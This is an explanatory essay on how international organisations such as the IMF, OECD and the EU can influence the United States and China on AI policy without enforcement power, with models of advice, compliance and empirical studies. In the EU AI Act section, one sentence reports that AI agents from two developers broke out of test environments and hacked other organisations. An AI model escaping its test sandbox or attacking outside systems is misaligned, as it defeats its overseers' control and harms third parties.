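# How international bodies can influence the leading AI states without any power to enforce

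## The dominant state, the adviser and the test of influence

International organisations advise governments far more often than they compel them. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, also reviews the economic policy of nearly every country. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich democracies, compares its members' policies on matters from unemployment to foreign aid. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) writes standards against money laundering and checks whether countries meet them. In 2026 the United Nations added a panel of scientists to assess artificial intelligence. A small country that needs a loan has an obvious reason to listen to such advice. It is much less clear why a very powerful country would, and the two states whose decisions matter most in AI are also the two that can most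 easily ignore international advice.

### Who leads, and why nobody can compel them

A dominant power, which political scientists often call a "hegemon", is a state strong enough in some field that other states cannot make it comply. The United States is the dominant power in AI, with China second.

The gap is widest in computing power. Import records and production data behind *Geopolitics of AI*, a tracker by the research group Epoch AI, suggest that 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The gap between the models themselves is smaller. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, American companies built every frontier model (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) from 2023 to the end of 2025. Chinese models trailed by four to fourteen months, and by seven on average.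 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. Although CAISI was assessing a rival country's model, its figure is close to Epoch's. In October two American models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, shared first place on Epoch's index, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

Some observers think the race between the two countries at the frontier of AI is closer than this. In the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calls the gap "narrow and fragile", and the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world soon after its release in July.

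In *International Organizations*, the political scientist Ian Hurd names the few bodies with real means of punishing a member. The IMF can withhold further loans, the UN Security Council can authorise military action, and the World Trade Organization can authorise trade sanctions. These powers give little leverage over the United States or China on AI. Neither country borrows from the IMF. Both are permanent members of the Security Council and can veto any enforcement action against themselves. The trade sanctions are for breaches of trade rules, and a government can supervise its AI laboratories badly without breaching any.

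There is also a legal reason, which applies to weak and strong states alike. With few exceptions, international rules bind a state only because it agreed to them, and it may withdraw that agreement. Strong states risk less by refusing or withdrawing. Hurd's example is the International Criminal Court. The United States helped to create it, then refused to join, and for many years punished other countries for joining.

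### What leverage looks like

Leverage is the ability to impose a cost, such as a fine, or withhold a benefit, such as a loan or access to a market. It depends on the relationship, so the same body can have a lot of leverage over one country and none over another.

The European Union's AI Act is the clearest current example in AI. The EU is an unusual international body because its members have given it the power to make binding law. The European Commission (the EU's executive) explains that the Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. *Article 101* of the Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Before it fines a company, the Commission must send the company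 its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission "request" that a company restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. A company that ignores the request can be fined under Article 101.

The Commission has held these powers since 2 August 2026 and has not yet fined an AI developer under them. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, whose AI agents broke out of test environments over the summer and hacked other organisations. The Act exempts research, and lawyers doubt that it covers incidents which happened during testing, so the Commission's leverage is limited even over companies. The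 EU cannot fine the United States government, and a developer that kept its model off the European market would be outside these rules.

### Three ways of giving advice

The bodies that matter for the rest of this subject have nothing like Article 101. They review and report, usually measuring a state against soft law, meaning written commitments, principles or standards that are not legally binding. Delegates of the member states negotiate these texts, with drafting help from the organisation's permanent staff (its secretariat), so every government sees the drafts and can fight over the wording. The final version is public, but a state that ignores it faces no legal consequences. Hurd answers critics who complain that states disregard UN General Assembly resolutions by pointing out that the UN Charter lets the Assembly only recommend, and that members never promised to carry its resolutions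 out.

Surveillance is an international body's regular review of a state's policies, which ends in published advice. The best-known form is the IMF's Article IV consultation, a usually annual review of each member's economic policy. Under the IMF's *Guidance Note for Surveillance Under Article IV Consultations* (2022), staff first write an internal policy note setting out their planned advice. They then visit the country, meet officials, businesses and civil society groups, and discuss their main findings with the government. Back in Washington, they write a report that also records the government's views. They may not show the government a draft or negotiate the report with it, but they may share tables and charts to check facts. They must already have raised every issue in the report with the government. The IMF's Executive Board, whose directors represent the member countries, normally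 discusses the report within 65 days of the end of the talks. The IMF needs the government's consent to publish the report, but presumes it unless the government objects.

A member that ignores the IMF's advice faces very few consequences. Members must consult with the IMF and give it data, but they have no duty to change domestic policies that harm other countries, as long as those policies promote their own stability. Even a government that refuses to hold the consultation gets only reminder letters and, after a long enough delay, a place on a list that the IMF publishes every six months. According to an Atlantic Council commentary, a new review of IMF surveillance is on its way to the Board, so some of these steps may change.

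*Peer Review*, Fabrizio Pagani's study of the OECD's practice, defines peer review as the systematic assessment of a state's performance by other states, with the aim of helping it make better policy and comply with agreed standards. The members also write the procedure. The OECD's *DAC Peer Review Methodology, Updated 2023*, which governs reviews of donor countries' foreign aid, took effect only after the donors on the committee had discussed, amended and approved it. Typically the secretariat drafts the report, examiners from a few member states ask the questions, and the reviewed government comments on the draft before the whole membership discusses it. The FATF's version, the mutual evaluation, adds a grade for each of its 40 recommendations. After publication, the reviewers rely on governments learning from one another or feeling pressure from their peers and the public, two possible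 effects that Thomas Conzelmann distinguishes in *Peer reviews*. The boundary between peer review and surveillance is not sharp, and IMF staff describe their own Board meeting as peer review.

In a scientific assessment, experts summarise what researchers know, how sure they are and where they disagree, often without making recommendations. Who sees the draft varies. On the UN's climate panel, governments comment on drafts and approve the short summary line by line, while the scientists keep control of the long chapters. The new UN panel on AI has 40 members and will report every year, according to Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. The General Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations record, and the United States cast one of the two votes against. A state cannot comply with a finding or fail to comply with it, so an assessment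 leaves less evidence of its influence than a graded review does.

### Five steps, and one more question

People who claim that a piece of advice "had influence" can mean very different things by it. It helps to separate five steps of uptake:

1. **Heard.** Officials who have a say in the policy received the advice and know what is in it.
2. **Answered.** The government responded on the record, even if only to reject it.
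3. **Cited at home.** Somebody inside the country used the advice in a domestic argument: a legislator in a hearing, say, or one ministry against another.
4. **Adopted.** A law, rule or budget changed in the recommended direction.
5. **Kept.** The change was still in force years later, ideally under a different government.

The third step matters because the people who cite advice often belong to a domestic group that already wanted the policy and can now point to an outside authority. The OECD has advertised this use of its reviews, saying they can help governments win support at home for difficult measures. But a state can skip steps, as when a ministry adopts a foreign body's proposal and deliberately avoids mentioning its source.

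The IMF calls influence on policy and debate "traction", and the word can refer to any of the five. In the 2022 guidance, better traction includes a more constructive dialogue between the IMF and its members, but a government can keep up a polite dialogue without changing any of its policies.

Even a full score on all five steps would not show that the advice had any effect. Showing that requires the counterfactual test, which is whether the state would have done the same thing at the same time without the advice. Timing matters because advice that brings a law forward by three years has had an effect even if the law would have passed anyway.

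Norland is an invented country whose companies own most of the world's cargo ships. A maritime council with no power over Norland recommends in a report that it inspect ship engines every two years and publish the results. In a written reply, the transport ministry accepts the inspections but objects to publication. A sailors' union quotes the report in parliament. A year later, parliament passes a law requiring both measures. Four years after that, a new government keeps the inspections but stops publishing the results.

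The inspections score five out of five on uptake, and publication scores four. But suppose the ministry had drafted the inspection rule and booked time in parliament for it before the council began its review, while publication appeared in no draft until the union proposed an amendment in the council's own words. Only publication would then pass the counterfactual test. The council's real achievement would be four years of published inspection results. Judging by the number of adopted recommendations, we would have wrongly picked the inspections.

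Neither score captures every kind of influence. Hurd argues that international organisations often work by shifting people's sense of what is normal, citing the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on Israel's wall as an example. The opinion did not bind Israel, but it changed the political setting in which Israel acted. Such effects may be real and large, but they are easy to assert, so a claim of this kind needs evidence that somebody in the advised state argued or decided differently.

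### Two traps

The dominant state often helped to write the standard that reviewers later praise it for meeting. If Norland's diplomats had negotiated the council's code and modelled it on Norland's existing law, a glowing review would reflect their negotiating skill rather than any change in Norland. Testing for influence means establishing what the state's law was when the standard was created and what changed afterwards. Self-reporting does not help here because, as Hurd observes, states are strongly inclined to present their conduct as fully compliant.

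The other trap is that advisers, even when acting in good faith, tend to recommend what a state already intends to do. IMF staff ask each government about its planned policies before they write, and IMF guidance defines useful advice as specific and practical. An economist who hears that a finance ministry is planning a tax reform will naturally have views on it. Some of the match may also come from advisers softening their advice, unasked, because they expect it to displease the government. The IMF bans sharing drafts to protect the independence of its staff's views. The government still decides whether the report is published, though under the guidance this must not affect the report's candour.

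Hurd describes the same problem at the International Court of Justice, which has almost no power to enforce its rulings. Most countries that lose a case there change their policy as the court requires. Perhaps they respect the law, or worry that nobody will sign agreements with them again. Or perhaps governments let a case run to judgment only when they can live with losing it. If so, the high compliance rate reflects which cases reach judgment and is not evidence of the court's power. The compliance rate alone cannot show which explanation is right.

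The dates can also make the adviser look less influential than it was. A government that knows a critical review is coming may fix the problem first, and the published report will then seem to recommend something already under way.

### Following a decision from the inside

Hurd's answer for the court is to look closely at the details of the case and its parties. Political scientists do this systematically through a method called process tracing. The researcher picks one decision, lists the links that would have to exist if the advice had caused it, and looks for evidence of each in drafts, minutes, letters, testimony and dates. The researcher must then test rival explanations against the same documents.

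Some evidence can only rule influence out. If Norland's officials decided on publication before the council's report existed in any form, the report did not cause the decision, but a later decision would not show that it did. Rarer evidence supports influence more strongly, such as an amendment that copies the council's wording, mistakes included. There is also nearly always a rival explanation. If an engine fire had killed forty people in Norland's main port that spring, parliament might have wanted published inspections even without a council, and the researcher would need to know whether anyone proposed them between the fire and the report.

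The method is limited because it handles one decision at a time and depends on records that governments may keep closed for decades. IMF staff, for instance, generally do not have to tell even their own Board about hypothetical policies that a government has raised with them informally. Successful advice in such conversations may leave no record, so finding no record of influence is weaker evidence against it than finding a record that contradicts it.

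## Why a state might act on advice it is free to ignore

Political scientists and lawyers have described at least six ways that advice could change a government's policy even when the adviser has no leverage. One report can work in several of these ways at once, but each leaves different evidence and fails for different reasons. A researcher tracing a decision from the inside therefore has to know which steps to look for.

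### Telling officials something they did not know

Ministers cannot follow every subject, so a warning from outside may be the first they hear of a problem. But they have good reason to distrust the warning, because an international body does not pay for the policies it recommends and so loses little by raising the alarm.

*International Organizations as Policy Advisors* (Fang and Stone) uses a game-theoretic model to work out when a government can believe a warning from an international body. The body gets an imperfect signal about whether a crisis is coming and either warns the government or does not. The government then sets the policy itself or hands the decision to a domestic expert, who has better information than the body. Changing policy places a burden on the government that neither the body nor the expert shares. If the burden is small, the government always leaves the decision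 to the expert, and if it is very large, the government never does. In between, a warning could change whether it does.

But if the expert is a neutral technocrat, the body always wants the expert in charge, so it would warn whatever its signal was. The government knows this and ignores the warning. If the expert is probably a zealot who would take drastic measures in any circumstances, the government can believe a warning, because the body does not want drastic measures without a crisis and so warns only when it sees one. If the expert probably prefers to do nothing, the government again can't believe a warning, because the body loses nothing by handing that person the decision. Oddly, this means international advisers persuade best when they are more moderate than a country's own experts.

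Fang and Stone apply this to Argentina and Brazil. In the early 1990s the IMF's alarm about hyperinflation strengthened the position of radical economists, whose plans to tie the currency to the dollar went further than the IMF liked. By the end of the decade those economists were the establishment, and the IMF was more alarmed than they were. It warned that the fixed exchange rates could not survive without budget cuts, but neither government listened until its currency collapsed. I would not rely heavily on this comparison.

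By the late 1990s, politicians in both countries had won elections by promising a fixed exchange rate. Abandoning it had become far more politically damaging, and that alone could explain why the warnings failed.

Advice can influence a state by informing its officials, but only if they did not already have the information. A small health ministry may learn a lot from a foreign report. To influence Washington this way, an international panel on AI would have to report something that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had missed, or that senior officials had refused to hear from the center.

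### Giving people at home something to use

A report can also influence a government through its own citizens. International agreements benefit some groups within a country and hurt others. In Xinyuan Dai's model in *Why Comply?* (2005), how far a government complies depends on how many votes each group can swing and how much each group knows about what the government is doing. An international body can add to that knowledge by publishing what the government has done. If the government has not kept its promises, the groups that were supposed to benefit can see this and vote against it. Dai illustrates the argument with the European agreements on acid rain.

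In *The Informational Role of International Institutions and Domestic Politics*, Fang (2008) asks why President George W. Bush, the leader of a dominant state, sought a Security Council resolution authorising force before the Iraq war when the Council might well refuse. In Fang's model, even a leader with a private agenda may have to behave like one who has none, because an international body's verdict can affect politics at home. This pressure has limits, as the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without a new resolution that explicitly authorised force.

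The political science blog Duck of Minerva (2013) discusses Stephen Chaudoin's objection that reports also inform the people who stand to lose from a policy. When the maritime council tells Norland's sailors that their engines need inspecting, it also tells Norland's shipowners that a costly law may be coming. If the owners are richer and better organised than the union, the report could leave the sailors worse off than if the council had published nothing. A researcher therefore has to count the people who used the report to fight the policy as well as those who used it in support. If nobody in the country mentioned the report, it did not influence the state through domestic groups.

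Dai's mechanism depends on elections, so it explains little about China. Fang and Stone built their model partly to fill that gap, since a leader in any political system has to decide which experts to trust.

### Embarrassment among colleagues

Officials who attend the same meetings year after year get to know one another, and most people dislike being the one whose country disagrees with the rest. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston, who studied Chinese diplomats in international security organisations, separates officials who come to believe the arguments they hear from those who go along to win approval and avoid isolation. The lawyers Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks call the pressure to conform to a surrounding group "acculturation", and distinguish it from persuasion and coercion.

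Officials' concern for their standing in an international group can change policy only if their government keeps sending the same people and they have enough influence at home to act on it. The early years of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar trade treaty, came close to meeting these conditions. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) quotes the trade lawyer Robert Hudec, who wrote that for most of the first decade, GATT meetings resembled a reunion of the officials who had drafted the code. These officials found it personally embarrassing to break rules they had helped to write.

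Lombardi and Woods (2008), in *The Politics of Influence*, concluded that the IMF does not organise its surveillance reviews in a way that promotes learning or socialisation. They found that surveillance had an effect in countries that depended on aid, where the IMF had bargaining power, but found only limited support for the idea that the IMF's information and standards influence other economies.

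Social pressure cannot explain a decision by people who neither attended the meetings nor heard from anyone who did. It may also have the opposite effect in a dominant state, whose delegates can win approval in their own capital for dissenting alone.

### Markets that read the report

A government that ignores a report may still have to deal with investors and travellers who believe it. In March 2003 the World Health Organization (WHO) issued global alerts about SARS, a new and deadly respiratory disease that had spread from southern China. China's health ministry had already kept two WHO teams from leaving Beijing to investigate. According to Fang and Stone, tourism and business travel to China then fell sharply, and Morgan Stanley cut its growth forecast for Asia outside Japan from 5.1% to 4.5%. On 2 April the WHO advised travellers to avoid Guangdong province and Hong Kong. On 17 April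 the Chinese government abruptly changed course, and within days it had replaced the health minister and the mayor of Beijing.

Fang and Stone read this as a case of persuasion, in which new leaders learned from the WHO how bad the outbreak was and then empowered their own health experts. The dates fit the economic explanation equally well. They also fit a third explanation, that the leaders were responding to a Chinese doctor's open letter to the Western press challenging the official figures. We would need a record of what the leaders said to each other in April to tell which of the three is right.

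Economists have measured market reactions to some kinds of published review. A report can influence a dominant state this way only if it contains information that is new to investors and they have somewhere else to put their money. Both conditions are hard to meet in the American case, because thousands of analysts already study the United States and a large share of the world's financial assets is there.

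### Rules that save everyone trouble

Some recommendations are worth following because everyone else follows them. Pilots and air traffic controllers, for example, need to use the same procedures, and which ones they use matters less. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Once a standard exists, nobody gains by departing from it, so nobody needs to enforce it.

Chayes and Chayes argue that officials lack the time to work out the costs and benefits of every policy, so they tend to follow an existing rule until something shows them that circumstances have changed. An official who wants to break the rule openly also has to persuade colleagues. The argument concerns treaties, which are binding, and should apply more weakly to soft law. But a ministry that has copied an international standard into its own manual may keep following it for the same reasons.

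Coordination stops being a reason to follow a standard once a state would gain by breaking it. A safety test that delays one AI laboratory while its rivals press ahead creates that incentive, so it is not a coordination game. A dominant state can also write its own standard and wait for everyone else to adopt it, an option that other states lack.

### Submitting to review so that rivals will

The last route applies especially to dominant states. A government may accept a review it finds useless or annoying so that its rival will accept one too.

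The logic comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two states would both be better off if both held back, but each does even better by cheating while the other holds back. If they meet repeatedly and each can see what the other did, the threat of retaliation can keep both from cheating. Dai notes that theorists assign international institutions the role of supplying the information that reciprocity and reputation depend on, but have seldom examined how the institutions do this. The arrangements vary widely. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty provides for international inspections, for example, while most human rights bodies have nothing comparable.

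Reciprocity can sustain only limited cooperation. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, give an example in which two countries each start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them equally. The threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to sustain a cut of 5%. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting, so they need longer retaliation, and even the threat of retaliating forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The figures depend on their assumptions, including an interest rate of 5%, but the pattern holds more widely in games of this kind.

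The dominant state will take part in an international review to learn about its rival only if it cares what the rival does and cannot find out more easily by itself. If American satellites or spies already reveal what Washington wants to know about China, a review adds little. A state that stayed in a review for years after its rivals had left would have to be there for some other reason.

### Would they have done it anyway?

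*Paths to Compliance* (2003) divides scholars of compliance into an enforcement camp and a management camp. The management camp's view is more encouraging for bodies without leverage. Chayes and Chayes argue that governments rarely set out to break their treaties. They fall short because treaties are vague, because some governments lack the staff or money to carry them out, and because circumstances change between signature and compliance. On this view, the remedies are clearer texts, technical help, openness about who is doing what, and a lot of discussion, while punishment is expensive and seldom works.

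Many writers in this camp point to how well states comply. Chayes and Chayes more cautiously say that nobody can measure the general level of compliance, and they offer the tendency to comply as a working assumption that suits their purpose.

Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is mostly good but argue that it proves little. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt the district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and counts equally few mistakes in both. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, not noticing that the orchestras with fewer rehearsals have switched to easier pieces.

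States choose their treaties as orchestras choose their music. So Downs and colleagues ask how "deep" a treaty is, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. This is the counterfactual test applied to a whole agreement. Several famous treaties do badly on it:

- The 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of land-based missile launchers at a time when the Americans were building none, and let the Soviets finish those under construction.
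- The follow-up agreement, SALT II, left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70%.
- Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, most of the cuts came before ratification.

Where cooperation deepened, enforcement usually grew with it. Under GATT, a country that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling against it. The World Trade Organization's members agreed to more demanding rules and also made retaliation automatic unless every member opposed it.

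Downs and colleagues acknowledge exceptions. The START treaty cut the strategic nuclear warheads it covered by 40% with little enforcement, but the Soviet system was falling apart, so nobody can say what Moscow would have done without a treaty. They also find cheating that vague treaty terms cannot explain. After the Washington naval treaty of the 1920s, Japan built the battleship *Yamato* 95% heavier than announced. The United States also exceeded the limits, with two aircraft carriers about 3,000 tons too heavy.

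Chayes and Chayes have a partial answer. They say a state chooses treaties that suit its interests, but may revise its view of those interests while negotiating. Before the ozone talks, the American position had to pass through the State Department, the Commerce and Energy departments, the Environmental Protection Agency, NASA and several White House offices. Officials who take part in that process may end up wanting something different. If so, the influence happened before there was a treaty to comply with, and counting violations would miss it.

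The evidence favours Downs and colleagues, because a high compliance rate is as ambiguous here as it is at the International Court of Justice. The problem is worse for advice than for treaties, since advisers can find out what a government already plans to do and then recommend it. Chayes and Chayes do suggest where to look for influence. Comparing a state's position when it enters a negotiation with its position when it leaves could reveal influence that no later review would detect.

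### Leverage that smaller states can bring

Even if an international body has no leverage over a dominant state, some of its members may have a little. *The power of the “weak” and international organizations* (Snidal, Hale and colleagues, 2024) lists what states that lack money and armies can do. They can form coalitions, or link an issue on which they are weak to one on which they are strong. Taiwan, for instance, has deliberately made the United States and others dependent on its semiconductors to gain some influence over its own security. Inside an organisation, weak states can hold stronger ones to the rules, get the rules changed, take a dispute to a friendlier forum, or threaten to leave. They can also build diplomatic or economic connections that make them hard to bypass, and try to change how everyone describes a problem.

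That last strategy needs the least leverage and comes closest to advice. During the HIV/AIDS epidemic, a group of countries led by India and South Africa worked with health experts, campaigners and journalists against strict drug patents. They presented the patents, which drug companies had defended as protection against piracy, as an obstacle to treating the sick, and won modest changes in trade rules despite the companies' fierce opposition. Small island states did something similar in climate talks by basing their case on principles that rich countries had already accepted, such as that polluters should pay.

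These are mostly success stories, and Snidal and colleagues make no claim about how often each strategy is used. Several of the strategies also depend on votes, courts or scarce goods, which a scientific panel does not have. Still, the cases suggest that a dominant state is more likely to act on a finding when a coalition is ready to repeat it in that state's own vocabulary.

### When the staff need the powerful state

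So far the adviser has given its honest view, except in Fang and Stone's model, where it is tempted to exaggerate. *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations*, by Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, models the opposite temptation at a lender like the World Bank. The lender's staff propose projects in poor countries, and its members approve or reject them by weighted vote.

Each project has a development value, which nobody knows exactly, and a political value to the hegemon, which everybody can see. The ordinary members care about development. In the main version of the model, the hegemon cares only about politics. The staff care about neither. They gain *b* if the members approve a project, lose *c* in preparing the proposal, and lose a further *r* in reputation if the members reject it. So they propose a project only when they think its chance of approval is at least (*c* + *r*) /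 (*b* + *r*).

The hegemon's vote changes a project's chance of approval. Suppose the hegemon has 16% of the votes, about the American share at the World Bank, and a simple majority decides. The staff then need about 40% of the remaining votes if the hegemon supports a project and about 60% if it objects. They therefore propose weaker projects that the hegemon likes and hold back decent ones that it opposes. Malis and colleagues call this "shading". It can happen without threats and even if the staff do not share the hegemon's politics.

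Staff shade their reports less when they are more expert. If they can judge projects accurately, the members trust their reports and vote for good projects whatever the hegemon thinks, so the staff stop worrying about its vote. Ordinary members gain from every improvement in expertise. The hegemon gains at first, because better-informed staff propose more projects of all kinds, including its favourites. Beyond a certain point, more expertise makes it worse off, and it may leave and withdraw its funding. If the staff had perfect expertise, a hegemon that disliked at least half of the projects would never join. The organisation can therefore survive only if its staff are expert enough to justify the members' contributions but not so expert that the hegemon leaves.

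The model fits some facts better than others. The voting record supports its assumption that the United States has no veto over ordinary loans. In more than 500 loan decisions at international lenders from January 1977 to April 1978, the United States voted against 10 loans and abstained on 17, and all 27 went through. But the record doesn't include projects that staff never proposed.

Malis and colleagues do not extend their model to reviews. In the model, the hegemon funds the institution and votes on loans to other countries, whereas in a review it is the country being examined. But a secretariat that needs a government's money, membership or consent to publish has a similar reason to avoid displeasing it. The IMF's own evaluators have found self-censorship among its staff. The way staff slant their advice in the model applies especially well to reviews. They disclose everything they know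 about the projects they propose and do so only by choosing which ones to put forward, so someone checking their reports would find nothing false in them.

### What a softened warning is worth

Suppose Norland's transport ministry knows from experience that 30% of new ship engine designs are dangerous. It cannot test them itself, so it relies on the maritime council, which either warns about a design or stays silent. A frank council warns about 90% of the dangerous designs and, by mistake, about 10% of the safe ones. A council that fears upsetting Norland's shipowners waits until it is very sure, and warns about only 30% of the dangerous designs and 2% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 designs, 300 are dangerous, and the results look like this:

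| | Frank council | Softening council |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about dangerous designs | 270 | 90 |
| Warnings about safe designs | 70 | 14 |
| Chance of danger after a warning | 79% | 87% |
| Dangerous designs met with silence | 30 | 210 |
| Safe designs met with silence | 630 | 686 |
| Chance of danger after silence | 4.5% | 23% |

A warning from the softening council is slightly more convincing than one from the frank council, because the softening council warns only when the case is overwhelming. But its silence is much less informative. Before asking anyone, the ministry put the danger at 30%. If the frank council gives no warning, that estimate falls to 4.5%, which is low enough to let a ship sail. If the softening council gives no warning, it falls only to 23%, so the ministry has learned almost nothing. A ministry that does not know the council softens its advice is even worse off,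 because it will treat a 23% danger as a 4.5% one.

An evaluator who reviewed only the published warnings could easily miss the 210 dangerous engines that the softening council left out of its reports. That council would look like the better adviser, because 87% of its warnings turn out to be right, against 79% of the frank council's.

Exaggeration has the opposite effect. If a council warned about every dangerous design and 90% of the safe ones, each warning would raise the ministry's estimate only from 30% to 32%, although the ministry could be sure that the few designs without a warning were safe. The council could limit both problems by publishing a probability for every design it examines, including the ones it thinks are fine. Its staff might still distort the numbers, but they could no longer mislead the ministry by leaving a design out, and the ministry could later check the numbers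 against the engines that failed.

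## Studies of many countries and experiments on public opinion

Tracing one decision can show why a government acted, but not how often advice works. To find that out, researchers compare many countries that received different advice, or give different information to randomly chosen groups of people and compare their answers. They use countries that got no advice, or respondents who got no information, to estimate what would have happened without it. Most of these researchers did not have a dominant state in mind, which limits how much we can learn about one from their results.

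### Oil laws after IMF advice

Governments that depend on revenue from oil, gas or minerals tend to overspend when prices are high and run short when prices fall. The IMF often advises them to put part of this revenue into a fund and limit withdrawals by law. Goes and Chapman (2022), in *Does “Toothless” IO Advice Matter?*, asked whether governments follow this advice when it comes in an Article IV report, which they can ignore without penalty.

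One study covers the 700 reports that the IMF published on 80 resource-rich developing countries between 2004 and 2019. In 253 of them, IMF economists used the staff appraisal, the section that contains their recommendations, to urge the government to change how it managed its natural resources. Over the same years, 33 of the 80 governments passed 53 laws or decrees on resource funds.

Goes and Chapman used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in countries that got the advice with the change over the same years in countries that did not. If both groups would have changed by the same amount without the advice, any extra change among the advised countries is the effect of the advice. Countries rarely change by the same amount, so the researchers also adjusted for resource income, income per head, new oil and gas finds, IMF loan programmes, and whether the finance minister had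 studied economics at an American graduate school.

Publishing a report made no significant difference by itself. When the staff specifically recommended reform, the probability of a new law rose gradually and peaked three years later. In a separate analysis of 535 reports, each additional mention of a resource term was associated with an increase of just over one percentage point in the chance of a law the following year. This increase is large because governments passed such laws in only about 4% of the country-years in the sample. *Can "Soft" Advice from International Organizations Catalyze Natural Resource Sector Reform?* (Goes and Chapman 2024), the journal version of the paper, reaches the same conclusion.

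But governments that already want an oil fund are more likely to raise the subject with the IMF. Two of the paper's examples seem to fit this pattern. ExxonMobil found oil off Guyana in 2015, the IMF recommended a legal framework for the money in 2017, and Guyana passed one in January 2019. But according to the IMF's 2017 report, the government had recently drafted the law and wanted the IMF's opinion of it. When the IMF first advised Ghana on its new oil field, in 2008, it praised a national consultation on oil revenue that the government had already begun. Ghana passed its law in 2011. In both countries the oil find probably prompted the advice as well as the law. The IMF may have improved the text, since Guyana adopted the framework it proposed, but both governments would probably have passed a law anyway.

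Goes and Chapman tried to address this problem in two ways. They calculated that even a hidden factor three times as strong as resource income, or as the minister's training, would not overturn their result. They also tried to isolate the part of the IMF's advice that was unrelated to a government's wishes, by multiplying each country's average number of resource mentions by the average for each year. I doubt that the second method solves the problem. In an oil boom, IMF staff discuss oil more, especially in countries that have a lot of it, and their governments also have the most reason to legislate on their own.

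The study measures whether governments adopted laws, not whether they kept or obeyed them. Ecuador ranks first with four laws, which created or regulated three different funds, while a country that got its fund right the first time would score lower.

The sample does not include the United States. It includes China, but China dropped out of the test of whether publication matters because it had published reports in 13 of the 16 years. The method needs several years without a report to estimate what a country would have done if none had been published.

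### Bond prices after IMF reports

An IMF report could also influence a government through the government's lenders. In *The IMF as a global monitor*, Breen and Doak (2021) looked at how interest rates on ten-year government bonds reacted to 428 Article IV consultations in 40 economies between 1997 and 2013. For each report, they used about a hundred trading days to estimate how the country's rate normally moved with American rates and, for high-income countries, German rates. They then measured how far the actual rate differed from the predicted one on the three days after publication.

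The average deviation was 10.5 basis points, or about a tenth of a percentage point. It was 16.9 in emerging economies and 7.2 in high-income ones, which fits the idea that a report matters more where investors have less information. The largest deviation was 140 basis points, for Romania in 2010.

These figures are hard to interpret because Breen and Doak removed the plus and minus signs before adding up the three days. A rise of two basis points followed by a fall of two counts as four. They did this to capture the total size of the reaction, but it means the measure is always positive, even if nobody read the report.

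Breen and Doak report a test of whether the average deviation in interest rates is above zero, but this test cannot show whether IMF reports have an effect. The deviations are counted without their signs, so their average would be above zero even if the reports had no effect. Suppose a rich country's interest rate ordinarily strayed from its predicted value with a standard deviation of three basis points a day. The average daily deviation, ignoring signs, would be about 2.4 basis points, which adds up to 7.2 over three days, exactly the figure for high-income countries. A standard deviation of seven would give 16.8, almost exactly the figure for emerging ones. I chose these standard deviations to illustrate the point, and the real ones may be lower.

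There is better evidence that rates reacted to news. The deviations faded within days, which constant background noise would not do. The final reports also moved rates by 13.4 basis points when the IMF had not published a preliminary statement, and by 8.0 when it had. By my calculation, about a third of this gap comes from the mix of countries, since 44% of the reports without a preliminary statement were about emerging economies, against 25% of the others. The rest may well be a real reaction to news.

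If so, it is not clear what the news was. Breen and Doak checked whether rates fell when the IMF raised its growth forecast and rose when the IMF lowered it, and found no consistent pattern. A government cannot easily learn from the market's reaction if rates could either rise or fall.

They also interviewed ten people who work in finance in London, New York and Dublin. Most called IMF reports one of their most important sources, especially on emerging markets, where the IMF can demand data that nobody else can get. One analyst said that a damning report might lead him to "sell first, and ask questions later". Others thought the IMF told them what they already knew.

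Neither the United States nor China is among the 40 economies. American bonds are the benchmark for all the others, so if an IMF report on the United States moved American interest rates, this method would count the change as part of normal world conditions.

### Ratings and rankings

Most governments want to avoid coming last in a published ranking. The best-known statistical evidence that this changes policy comes from a dominant state, the United States, grading other countries. Since 2001 the US State Department has published a yearly report on human trafficking that puts countries in Tier 1 (the best), Tier 2 or Tier 3. In 2004 it added a watch list between Tiers 2 and 3.

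Kelley and Simmons, in *Politics by Number*, followed up to 160 countries from 2000 to 2011 and recorded when each one made all forms of trafficking a crime, which 107 of them did. In any given year, a country that appeared in the report was 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to pass such a law as a similar country that did not. The chance also varied with the rating:

| Rating | Chance of passing a law in a given year, compared with countries outside the report |
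|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 2.6 to 3.4 times |
| Tier 2 | 1.7 to 1.9 times |
| Watch list | 4.6 to 4.9 times |
| Tier 3 | 7.2 to 8.2 times |

A country's first fall to the watch list or Tier 3 roughly doubled its chance of legislating three years later.

Tier 1 countries passed laws sooner than Tier 2 countries, which is surprising if bad ratings drive reform. Kelley and Simmons suggest that governments with a good rating want to protect it. Alternatively, the State Department may give good ratings to governments that are about to legislate. Either explanation fits Austria and Australia, which both entered the report in Tier 1 in 2004 and passed full laws in 2004 and 2006.

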